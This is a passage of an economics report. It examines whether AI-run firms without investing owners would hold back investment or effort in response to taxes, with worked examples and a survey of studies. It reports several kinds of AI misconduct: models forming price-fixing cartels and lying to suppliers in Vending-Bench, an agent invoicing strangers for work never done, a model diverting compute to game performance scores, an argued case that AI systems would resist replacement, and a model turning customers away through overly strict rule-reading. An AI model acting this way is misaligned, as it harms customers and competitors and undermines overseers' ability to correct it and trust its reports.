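Everyone who ran these firms had something personal at stake. Hungarian managers wanted larger plants, Soviet managers wanted a bonus and an easier year, Yugoslav workers wanted higher pay before they retired, and Chinese executives wanted promotion. The theories predict the firms' behavior only because they assume these interests. The firm in Ward's model shrinks when prices rise because its members care about income per head. An AI system managing the same factory would have no income of its own to protect.

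Removing the investing owner led to too much investment in Hungary, concealed output in the Soviet Union and land speculation in China. Nobody could have predicted these results from the absence of an owner alone, because they depended on what the people in charge wanted and what the state rewarded. Those people responded to rewards, and an AI manager similarly responds to the objective its developers or operators have given it, but this similarity does not show how the AI would respond. AI systems would also need a reason to hold back effort, and that reason might differ from a Soviet manager's.

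Political differences also limit the comparison. In the last step of Lindblom's mechanism, voters punish a government for unemployment, but among these governments only Denmark's faced competitive elections. A Soviet planner could tolerate queues that would have ended a politician's career in Sweden. The cases are therefore better evidence of how firms behave without investing owners than of how much an elected government would give up to keep such firms producing.

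Beijing could get firms without investing owners to invest more in the middle of a crisis because it decided which of their managers would be promoted. Promotion does not motivate an AI manager, so to get the same result, a government would have to change the system's objective or the limits within which the system pursued it.

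## AI systems whose objectives lead them to cut back

An owner turns down a project because the money would benefit them more elsewhere. An AI manager has no such preference unless its training or instructions supply one. The AI manager of a firm without an investing owner could have many different instructions, and only some of them would lead it to cut back when taxes rise.

### Four managers and one tax

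The project in the original tax example costs 100 and returns 112 after a year. A 60 percent tax on the profit leaves 4.80, while foreign bonds pay 5 untaxed. Suppose four firms with no owner each have 100 of their own money and an AI manager, and each manager has a different instruction.

| Manager | Instruction | At a 50% tax | At a 60% tax | Stops building when the tax passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
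| Return maximiser | Earn the highest return after tax | Builds, keeps 6 | Buys bonds, keeps 5 | About 58% |
| Output maximiser | Produce as much as possible while covering costs | Builds, keeps 6 | Builds, keeps 4.80 | No rate up to 100% |
| Budget spender | Spend the full 100 on domestic projects this year | Builds, keeps 6 | Builds, keeps 4.80 | No rate up to 100% |
| Domestic return maximiser | Earn the highest return, but hold no assets abroad | Builds, keeps 6 | Builds, keeps 4.80 | 100% |

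The return maximiser buys the bonds because 5 is more than 4.80, even though nobody will ever spend the difference. The output maximiser only needs to get its 100 back, and a tax on profit cannot prevent that. The budget spender does not consider the return. The domestic return maximiser would also prefer 5 to 4.80, but its only alternative is cash that earns nothing.

An AI manager's objective can lead it to cut back investment in response to a tax, as an owner would, if the objective depends on the after-tax return and the manager is free to put the money elsewhere. If either condition is missing, the firm still builds the plant and pays the tax.

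Whether a higher rate raises government revenue depends on the mix of managers. Raising the rate from 50 to 60 percent brings in an extra 1.20 from each project that still goes ahead and loses 6 from each one that no longer does. The government therefore gains revenue as long as return maximisers who can invest abroad control fewer than one project in six.

The other instructions have drawbacks too. An output maximiser would build a plant that cost 100 and returned only 101, and a budget spender would accept one that returned 90, much like the Hungarian managers with their investment hunger. The domestic return maximiser wastes less but has a reason to look for ways round the restriction, such as paying a foreign supplier years in advance for computing capacity.

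The source of the firm's money also matters. If the output maximiser had borrowed its 100 at 5 percent and could not deduct the interest, it would owe 105 and have only 104.80 after tax, so it could not cover its costs and would not build. The lender's required return would then limit how high the tax could go, even though the manager was not seeking returns.

### Who sets the objective

A legislature could require AI-run firms to follow one of these instructions, or a developer could train it into the model, but either would find it hard to check the result. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to an incomplete contract. A designer cannot specify in advance everything a system should do, so even if the system reliably optimises something, nobody can be certain what. Some economists have also found in experiments that language models choose much as a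 textbook economic agent would, while others question whether the models' preferences are stable or can be steered.

Restrictions on where a firm may put its money are easier to enforce than rules about what its AI manager must maximise, because a bank can block a transfer abroad without knowing the manager's objective. A government that wanted to escape the investors' veto would therefore do better to rely on such restrictions.

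Firms with owners could choose an AI manager's objective to win lower taxes from the government. Economists have long known that a negotiator can gain by sending an agent who is less eager to reach a deal. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human agent's. Suppose an owner would accept any return above 5 percent but gives the AI manager a fixed minimum of 7 percent. A proposed plant would return 6 percent after a 50 percent tax, so the manager refuses to build it. If the government believes that the instruction is final, it has to cut the tax to just under 42 percent to get the plant.

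The owner risks earning 5 from bonds instead of 6 from the plant, in the hope of earning 7. The government can be stubborn too, for example by fixing the rate in law. If neither gives way, the country loses the plant. Hadfield and Koh warn that the freedom to choose agents' preferences could lead to this kind of race to the bottom, in which both sides destroy gains they could have shared.

### Whether every goal needs money

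Arbel and colleagues give a reason to think that an AI manager might respond to taxes even if it isn't instructed to maximise returns. Their "resource constraint thesis" holds that any agent with a goal needs resources to pursue it. An AI that runs a vending machine needs stock, and one that searches for new drugs needs data and equipment. Above all, every AI needs computing power to run. Extra computing power is also more useful to an AI than extra food is to a person, because it allows more copies, longer reasoning and more memory.

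The thesis builds on an older idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means. It assumes only that an AI recognises that it will fail without resources, not that it fears being switched off or cares about its own existence.

If the thesis is right, tax should affect the output maximiser's decisions, because this year's profit pays for next year's plant. The size of the effect depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose it reinvests everything and values output equally in every year. If it builds now, it produces 112 this year and has 104.80 to invest next year. If it buys bonds instead, it has 105 to invest next year, which is 0.20 more, but produces nothing this year.

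With n years left after this one, each unit of money in the fund will eventually produce

v = 1.12 × (1.048^n − 1) / 0.048

units of output. Buying bonds first makes sense only when 0.20 × v is more than 112, which requires n to be at least 69. An output maximiser would therefore respond to the 60 percent tax as an investor does only if it planned 70 years ahead. At a 90 percent tax the plant adds just 1.20 to the fund, and a manager that planned 25 years ahead would start with bonds.

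The thesis is therefore correct that almost any long-term goal gives an AI some interest in returns, but that interest can be much weaker than an investor's. This government could raise its tax far above 58 percent before losing the plant.

Some goals would not lead an AI to withhold investment even in the long run, because the AI may not care who holds the money. Arbel and colleagues contrast an AI that wants users to get help, whichever copy of itself provides it, with one that wants to provide the help itself. The same distinction applies to taxes. Suppose an AI manager wants as many children as possible to be vaccinated, and the government would spend the tax on vaccines just as efficiently. The plant then provides 12 for vaccines at any tax rate and the bonds provide 5, so the manager builds the plant. If it trusted only its own vaccination programme, it would compare the 4.80 left after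 tax with the 5 from the bonds, and buy the bonds.

Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI system's need for resources helps regulators. They propose that AI-run companies hold their own assets, which courts could take when a company causes harm. This gives the AI manager a reason to take precautions. But a manager that avoids fines because it needs the money has the same reason to avoid taxes. A government that uses financial incentives to control AI-run firms should expect them to respond to its tax policy as well.

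### Competition between AI-run firms

Even if many AI systems started out indifferent to returns, competition might remove them. Arbel and colleagues argue that a company whose AI managers have conflicting goals will exhaust its assets, lose the ability to buy computing power and fail. The surviving companies will be those that pursue coherent goals. Those goals need not include profit, but the argument extends to returns, since a firm that earns more can afford to grow faster.

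At a 60 percent tax this process would be slow. Over 30 years, 100 grows to 432 at 5 percent and to 408 at 4.8 percent. At a 90 percent tax the difference is large, because the plant earns only 1.2 percent after tax, and 100 grows to just 143. But the return maximiser's 432 is in foreign bonds, and the only firms still producing in the country are those whose managers ignored the tax. If the government later cut the tax, the return maximiser could come back with three times as much money as the firms that had stayed.

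Selection works differently when money cannot leave the country. Suppose an output maximiser keeps choosing plants that return 101 a year on every 100 invested, while a domestic return maximiser chooses plants that return 112. With a 60 percent tax on profits, an initial 100 grows over 30 years to 113 under the output maximiser and to 408 under the domestic return maximiser. Competition strongly favours the manager that seeks a higher net return, but that manager goes on investing at home because selection does not create an outside option.

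People also help select the models. Arbel and colleagues expect developers to build models that are less likely to ruin their companies, and users to learn which models manage best. Most of those users will probably want a profit, so a firm with no owner might run on a model that other firms' owners chose because it earned good returns. A government could weaken selection by rescuing firms that lost money, as socialist governments did, but it would have to pay for the rescues.

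### Algorithms that raise prices

A system can also learn to hold back without being instructed to. *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence, from a simulation in which two simple learning programs sold competing products and reset their prices every round. Each program could choose among 15 prices and kept a record of only the previous round. It estimated the long-run profit from each choice, usually picked the one with the highest estimate and occasionally tried another.

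The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. In a typical setup, their profits were about 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

The researchers then made one program cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, which made the first cut unprofitable, and within a few rounds both were back near the old price. The second program's pricing was therefore conditional on its rival's behaviour. Hadfield and Koh cite later research suggesting that such programs may keep prices high partly because they stop exploring too soon to learn that undercutting is profitable. If so, some of the high prices result from a failure of learning and not from a strategy.

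In principle, a program could learn to treat a government as the pricing programs treated a rival. If ministers lowered taxes whenever investment fell, a program that earned more after each tax cut might learn to cut investment to bring about another. But the pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy, and a government may change its profit tax only once in several years.

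Language models do not need to learn by trial and error in this way, because their training text already describes how businesses compete. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave the pricing task to agents based on GPT-4, which quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose above that level. Prices were higher when the instructions told the agents not to undermine profitability, and lower when the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more.

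Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. In places with two stations, profit margins rose only when both had adopted it.

### Cartels in simulated vending machines

Newer models have formed cartels openly, by email. Andon Labs, the company behind Andon Market, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena in which several models operate vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. In a test that Futurism described in February 2026, a Claude model organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so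 that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which wrote to each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Human cartels have often collapsed because members broke their agreements in this way. A group of AI managers that tried to organise a capital strike would face the same problem, since each could gain by investing while the others held back.

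Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Both models were told to make as much money as they could. The difference therefore came from something other than the stated objective, most likely their training, so officials who read only the instruction could not have predicted it.

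Opus 5.5 refused to collude, but it still lied to suppliers about what their competitors charged and refused refunds to customers. In one run it told a new supplier that it had been paying about 21% less than it really had. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, yet earned more than any of the three models in the September test.

### Power stations that stay idle

A firm can also raise prices by producing less, which is closer to the kind of withholding this report covers. Electricity is a natural place to look for this because power is costly to store and customers cannot quickly do without it. Tellidou and Bakirtzis (2007), in *Agent-Based Analysis of Capacity Withholding and Tacit Collusion in Electricity Markets*, simulated a small network with two competing generating companies. Each company was a learning program that adjusted its offers to the market according to the profit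 it earned. The programs learned to keep some of their capacity off the market, which raised the price of the rest.

A company can sometimes raise its profit by cutting output. For example, a hypothetical company has two power stations, each of which can supply 100 megawatts at a running cost of 20 per megawatt-hour. If both run, the market price is 30 per megawatt-hour and the company earns 2,000 an hour after running costs. If it shuts one down, the price rises to 45 and the company earns 2,500 an hour from the other.

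This kind of withholding does not depend on the profit tax. At a tax rate of 50 percent, the company keeps 1,000 with both stations running and 1,250 with one. At 60 percent, it keeps 800 with both and 1,000 with one. It leaves a station idle at either rate, so a tax cut would not bring the station back. A price cap of 30 would, because running one station would then earn only 1,000 before tax.

The pricing and electricity experiments therefore concern market power, which lets a firm gain by making its product scarcer or more expensive. The investors in Lindblom's mechanism do not need any influence over prices. A government could face both problems with AI-run power stations, but they would need different remedies. Lowering taxes for a company that was withholding supply to raise prices, for example, would just give away revenue.

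### Simulated workers who pay tax

Experiments on taxation are more directly relevant. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a small simulated economy in which learning agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. The agents differed in skill, so some earned more from each house. A second learning system acted as the government. It set the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each simulated tax year and shared the revenue equally among the agents.

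In the main experiments, the government system scored about 16 percent higher than a standard formula from tax theory on a measure that multiplied total production by equality of income. The agents adapted to the taxes in ways nobody had programmed. Some high earners learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which reduced their total tax.

These agents cut back because the researchers gave them an objective that subtracted a penalty for gathering and building from the benefit of income. Suppose an agent earns 10 from another house, and the penalty for the effort is 4.50. It builds at a 50 percent tax, which leaves 5, but not at 60 percent, which leaves 4. With no penalty, it would build at any tax below 100 percent. Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, whereas designers can, at least in principle, give AI agents objectives that leave them no reason to shirk.

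*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models. Up to 100 simulated workers, with incomes and backgrounds based on American census data, decided how much to work while another model adjusted the tax brackets. The researchers again specified what each worker should value. Both projects show that AI systems can respond sensibly to a tax when their objective gives them a reason to. They are weaker evidence about an AI manager, which decides how to invest a firm's money and does not have to trade income against free time.

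### Running a business for profit

To do an investor's job, current models would also need to judge returns well. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the vending-machine test in February 2025. In that original version, even the best models sometimes misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and never recovered. That spring, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a real vending machine in Anthropic's office. People supplied both the model's objective and its constraint. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

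Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current, harder version of the test, which added dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. A mid-November ranking in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515.

Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. It suspected throughout that it was taking a test, and recalled details from the paper about the benchmark. When a supplier went out of business, the model assumed someone had arranged this. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it paid 40 percent more than necessary because it bargained weakly. Andon Labs thought the model's reluctance to take risks explained only part of the poor result. Fable 5.2 invested less than it could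 have because it distrusted its surroundings, not because returns had fallen. An AI manager that mistook a tax announcement for a test could be just as hard to predict.

Models have done much worse with real money. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs asked three models to devise their own businesses and make as much profit as possible, and all 15 businesses lost money. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a browser and no human help.

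| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Andon Labs said it had won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Fable sold funeral programmes and building-permit reports, but spent more on advertising than the sales brought in.

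This is the nearest case so far to an AI manager that holds on to real money because the expected return is poor. Astra chose to keep most of its capital in cash, which earned nothing. Its excessive caution about the rules may partly explain this, and 77 hours is little time to build a business. No policy changed during the test, so the result does not show whether Astra would have spent more if conditions had improved.

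The agents in another trial were even less active. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing, and almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. They may have judged that no opportunity was worth the cost, or they may have run out of ideas. Others acted in ways no owner would want, including one that sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had never done.

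The seven agents used about $2,800 worth of computing, which Bottleneck Labs paid for, and spent $360 on transactions. The losses in Andon Labs' trial leave out the cost of running the models. None of these businesses could have paid for its own computing, so the pressure that Arbel and colleagues describe did not yet apply to them. Like a socialist firm, each could keep operating because somebody else covered its losses.

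None of these experiments tested how AI-run firms across an economy respond to government policy. Andon Labs could adapt its simulated year to test this on a small scale. It could tax each model's profits at 50 percent, raise the rate to 60 percent after four months and lower it again after eight, while offering a savings account as an alternative. Unlike an output maximiser, a return maximiser should move money into savings when the tax rises and back when it falls.

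The vending machines would first have to become much less profitable. A model that turns $500 into more than $16,000 in a year would earn more from the machine than from a 5 percent savings account at any profit tax below about 99.8 percent. Even a clear response from a few vending machines would be weak evidence about a whole economy, where other firms lose customers when one firm cuts back and the government also reacts.

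## Performance that declines and effort that is held back

Output can fall because an AI manager decides to buy foreign bonds instead of building a plant. It can also fall without any such decision, because vans wear out or a model makes more mistakes. If AI-run production got worse whenever a government raised taxes or tightened rules, ministers might come to fear that decline as they now fear a loss of investment.

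Such a decline would constrain a government the way investors do only if it met three conditions. Output must fall because of the tax, not at random. The government must be able to see the decline, since ministers don't give way to a loss they don't know about. And output must recover when the policy is reversed. Ministers who foresee permanent damage may decide against a tax, but once the damage has happened they gain little by withdrawing the tax.

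### Less money for repairs and computing

Suppose a delivery firm with an AI manager and no owner takes in 10 million a year. It spends 9 million on fuel, loans and new vans, and the other 1 million on repairs and the computing that plans its routes. The government then introduces a 2 percent levy on revenue, which costs the firm 200,000 a year. The manager has instructions to deliver as many parcels as possible, but it has nothing else to cut, so it postpones repairs and buys less computing, and parcels start to arrive late.

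*Teaming Up with AI (2026)* treats an AI agent's computing use as its effort, and describes an adjustable effort level that defaults to the middle setting. A firm that turns the setting down saves money immediately but may get worse routes. If the government withdraws the levy, the firm can turn the setting back up the same day.

The vans recover more slowly. After two years the government has collected 400,000, but the neglected vans might need 800,000 of extra work. The firm's restored budget covers only normal repairs, so parcels keep arriving late after the levy ends. The country has also lost more than the government collected, and dependence on investors begins with this kind of loss.

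This decline responds to policy, and part of it is reversible. It is harder to notice than a cancelled factory, because customers may blame traffic or the software for late parcels. The government could easily prevent it by exempting repairs and computing from the levy, much as a full deduction stops a profit tax from deterring investment. Most profit taxes already let firms deduct these costs.

### Rules that remove data or functions

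A privacy law might require the same firm to delete its records of when customers are at home. More deliveries would then fail because customers are out. The law causes this decline, and the firm can measure it by comparing failed deliveries before and after the law. If parliament repeals the law, the firm can collect the records again, but if a developer has retrained a model to remove some function, restoring it may require further retraining.

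Rules of this kind could therefore pass the test, but the loss comes from the rule itself, not from anyone's response to it. A state-owned delivery service would lose just as much. Parliament has to weigh privacy against punctual parcels, just as it weighs road safety against travel time when it sets a speed limit, and it does not depend on an investor in either case.

Ministers would find it harder to weigh the harm a rule does in areas it was not meant to affect. Chinese rules on political content may have done such harm to computer code.

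### Worse code for Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security firm CrowdStrike, reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, for example that it was a financial institution or that Uyghurs ran it. It tried 121 combinations of these details and sent each version of each task five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

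Another language model scored the security of each program from 1 to 5. A human scored 85 of the programs for comparison, and the scoring model was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1's programs were vulnerable 19 percent of the time when the prompt had no added details, and 27.2 percent of the time when it described an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused 45 percent of the requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the program. In a follow-up test, it built a website for Uyghurs with no working login, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Its website for a football fan club had much less severe flaws.

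Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked especially bad results, since the 27.2 percent applies to one very specific customer. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes an earlier Washington Post report on the research that supports this suspicion, putting the share of flawed answers at 22.8 percent for industrial control systems in general. If both figures come from the same tests, nearly half of the increase came from the type of system, not the mention of Tibet. Each combination produced 250 programs, so mentioning Tibet raised the number of flawed ones from 57 to 68, a difference that chance might explain. The Post's figure of 42.1 percent for systems run by the Islamic State is harder to dismiss.

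An attempt to repeat the finding failed. A user of the discussion forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz, tested two of the political phrases and a neutral one on 282 programming samples, graded them with a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and saw no noticeable difference. But CrowdStrike had left out many details of its study design, and the testers had no background in security.

A later study points the other way. In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code* reports that code quality fell on average when certain details suggested that the user worked for the US government.

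CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish why R1's code varied. Its staff and other experts have suggested several causes:

- DeepSeek may be sabotaging these customers on government orders. People would then be withholding good code deliberately, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.
- The training data may be uneven. Programmers in Tibet may have published less code, or worse code, than programmers elsewhere. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* notes that this would fit another result, that R1 wrote its safest code for the United States.
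- The model may infer from a region's reputation as rebellious that it should produce flawed code, without any instruction to do so.
- The flaws may be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow matter changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and the association may then have affected its code.

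*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 answered multiple-choice questions less accurately when told that the user had little education, spoke English poorly or lived outside the United States.

R1's flaws would be a poor substitute for an investors' veto. They became more or less frequent depending on the words in the prompt, without any change in government policy. An official who received one bad program could not have seen this pattern, which took thousands of prompts to find. Deleting the word "Tibet" would presumably have improved the code with the law unchanged. Even if China's rules caused the problem, repealing them would not alter the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded.

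Such a flaw would constrain a government only if the government's policy triggered it. For example, a model might write worse code for every ministry in a country that had nationalised its data centres, and better code once the country had sold them. CrowdStrike did not test any trigger of this kind.

### Working less when others take the proceeds

AI systems with goals of their own might put in less effort when they gain nothing by working. Goldstein and Salib, who proposed the A-corp with Arbel, make this argument in an essay for a non-profit, the Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches people in intelligence and in the ability to carry out long plans. The argument has five premises:

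1. AGI systems will have some goals that people did not intend. Every leading model today is misaligned to some degree in this sense, and nobody knows how to prevent it.
2. The proceeds of their work would help them pursue those goals, for instance by paying for computing.
3. The law lets owners take all the proceeds. An AI system cannot own property, enforce a contract or refuse work, and its owner may delete it.
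4. Workers who keep none of what they produce have reason to do as little as possible.
5. Supervision and punishment cannot make up for the lost effort.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that AGI systems will shirk unless they can keep part of what they earn. They add that systems without rights would have little reason to invent anything and could not move to the work where they were most useful. For example, OpenAI would be unlikely to let its best model work for Anthropic.

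The evidence for the fourth premise comes from human history. The essay cites research by Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who found that the abolition of Russian serfdom raised industrial output by 39 to 86 percent. But serfs got tired, so they benefited from rest. An AI system gains from doing less only if it has a better use for the effort. If the computing it saves goes back to its owner, doing less doesn't advance its own goals.

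The fifth premise has more support. Goldstein and Salib expect AGI to be harder and more expensive to surveil and punish than people, and doubt that any supervisor could know enough to assign each system to its best use.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an AI agent that does have another use for its effort. The agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as scoring well on a performance test without delivering the software the firm wanted. It values both the firm's profit and the score, and diverts capacity until

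m × Π′ = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Here Π′ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful computing, and m is the share of profit that people expect to keep after a possible economy-wide loss. The right-hand side is the gain in score from diverting one more unit, which shrinks as the diverted amount, b, grows. ψ and b₀ are constants.

Pinter's equation does not include a tax. But if the agent valued only after-tax profit, a tax at rate t would multiply the left-hand side by (1 − t). Suppose the firm has 100 units of capacity, and b₀ and ψ/(mΠ′) are both 10. The agent then diverts 10/(1 − t) − 10 units, which is 10 units at a 50 percent tax and 15 at 60 percent. If the government cuts the tax from 60 percent back to 50 percent, useful work rises from 85 units to 90.

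Like an investor's response, this one follows policy and reverses when the policy does. It would probably be smaller across a whole economy, because in Pinter's model a shortage of useful computing lowers wages, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. But Pinter also assumes that diversion makes the economy-wide loss more likely, which encourages further diversion. The model can therefore have two outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot. If a tax pushed an economy into the high-diversion outcome, the economy might stay there after the government withdrew the tax.

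To gauge the scale, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion for now. This is weak evidence because nobody has measured these values and the answers came from the kind of system being assessed.

A government would struggle to see the lost effort, just as Soviet planners could not see the capacity that managers hid because of the ratchet effect. Unlike those planners, an AI system's owner could run two copies of it on the same task, let one keep a larger share of the proceeds, and compare their output. If the copies performed equally well, the owner would have some reason to doubt that pay mattered.

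### The case for contracts and property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for the same rights as a way to prevent violence between people and AGI. They reason that a company would want to replace a system that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent, so the first system has reason to resist. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

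Contracts would give both people and AI systems something to lose. An AI system might develop a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain that small, though not a promise to refrain from war. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than an attack could bring. The system would need property rights, because otherwise anyone could seize the computing time it had earned. It would also need the right to sue over injuries, because otherwise people could force it to work by threatening to destroy it.

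The calculation gives a trade in the distant future the same value as one today. If each side valued every successive trade just 0.06 percent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth no more than 5,000. With one trade a day, that means valuing a trade a year from now about 20 percent less than one today. The argument therefore works best for parties that are patient or trade very often.

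Salib and Goldstein also consider whether governments might tax AI systems so heavily that the systems' rights became worthless. They reply that few governments tax foreign companies or immigrants this heavily, although neither can vote, because extortionate taxes would destroy the gains from granting them rights. This resembles Lindblom's account of business, with AI systems in place of investors.

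In their essay for the Windfall Trust, they nevertheless rely on taxes to deal with inequality. They imagine that AI systems with rights consume half of all resources, and argue that people still gain once faster growth has made output more than double what it would be without those rights. If growth rose from 3 to 5 percent a year, that would take about 36 years, and until then people would have less. Taxing the AI systems could shorten the wait, but it would also weaken the incentive to work that the rights were meant to give them.

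### Training AI systems to work willingly

Owners could instead try to train AI systems that work without pay. A system whose only goal is that parcels arrive on time loses nothing when somebody else takes the profit, provided the firm can still pay its bills. Designers choose what to train for, and the only unintended goals they need to avoid are those the system could pursue better by working less. Competition should help, because a company whose model held back effort would lose customers to one whose model did not.

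Today's models partly support this reply, since they write software for paying customers and receive nothing for it. But none of them can own anything, so nobody knows whether they would work harder if they could own something.

Training also rewards the behaviour developers can observe, and a system that works willingly may look the same as one that works for some further purpose. In October 2026 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that a model sometimes reasons about how its conduct in training will shape later models. Salib and Goldstein discuss a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI systems to want to obey the law. They argue that, as well as being trained this way, the systems should be able to lose money when they break the law.

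### Property rights would bring back the investor

An AI system that could lose money could also save it, lend it or invest it abroad. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems should own their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the computing resources they need to exist. This right would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. If many systems owned the data centres they ran on, they would hold a large part of the country's capital and could decide whether to replace that capital.

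Systems with such rights would be investing owners, as the delivery firm's AI manager would be if it owned the firm. If a return maximiser bought foreign bonds to avoid a tax, the government could not simply change its instructions, because the system would own the money. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI companies could receive a share of their systems' earnings, which would keep human investors involved.

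Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would let AI systems become rich, and propose duties in return. The law might forbid a system from improving its own abilities without human oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence. None of these duties would stop it from investing abroad. A government could ban foreign assets too, but that would restrict the property that was supposed to make the system work harder.

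A narrower right might avoid some of the problem. An AI system could earn computing time that it had to use within a month and could not sell or save. It would have a reason to work, and it might work less if the government taxed that time, but it could not cancel plans for a factory. It would resemble the workers in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, who spend everything they earn and leave investment to others.

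## Dependence on a service compared with dependence on investors

Service dependence is reliance on a working service that would be harmful to lose or hard to replace, whatever its supplier wants. An AI-run delivery firm could limit what a government can do even if it never bought foreign bonds, held back effort or asked for a share of what it earns. If every pharmacy relied on its deliveries and no other firm could take them over, ministers could tax it heavily but could not close it without disrupting the pharmacies.

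### Value and alternatives

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) defined dependence broadly enough to cover both services and investors. Someone building a house depends more on a lender the more they want the house, and less if they can easily borrow elsewhere. Emerson also counted the difficulty of switching, so having ten other lenders does little to reduce a builder's dependence if qualifying for a loan from any of them would take a year.

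Emerson defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A. Since each side may need the other, there are two equations:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

The less dependent party in a relationship has the advantage. Power in this sense belongs to the relationship. For example, when a second lender opens in town, the original lender loses power over a builder who needs a loan, even though the lender is no poorer.

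In Emerson's account, A's power over B shows only when A demands something that B would rather refuse. A system that supplied a country's electricity and never demanded anything would therefore show no power over the country, however much the country needed the electricity. Emerson also assumed that A is a person or a group. If the supplier is neither, the country's dependence may instead give power to anyone who can interrupt the supply.

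The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the consequences of interrupting trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). By the late 1930s Bulgaria sent more than half of its exports to Germany but accounted for only a tiny share of German trade. Ending that trade would have ruined many Bulgarians and barely inconvenienced Germany, which gave Germany leverage over Bulgaria. Liu and Yang point out in *International Power* (2025) that every government has some power of this kind because it controls its borders and has authority over its own firms.

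Liu and Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. They also found that worsening relations lead countries to adjust their trade to gain more of this influence before a dispute. A supplier country may therefore encourage dependence deliberately.

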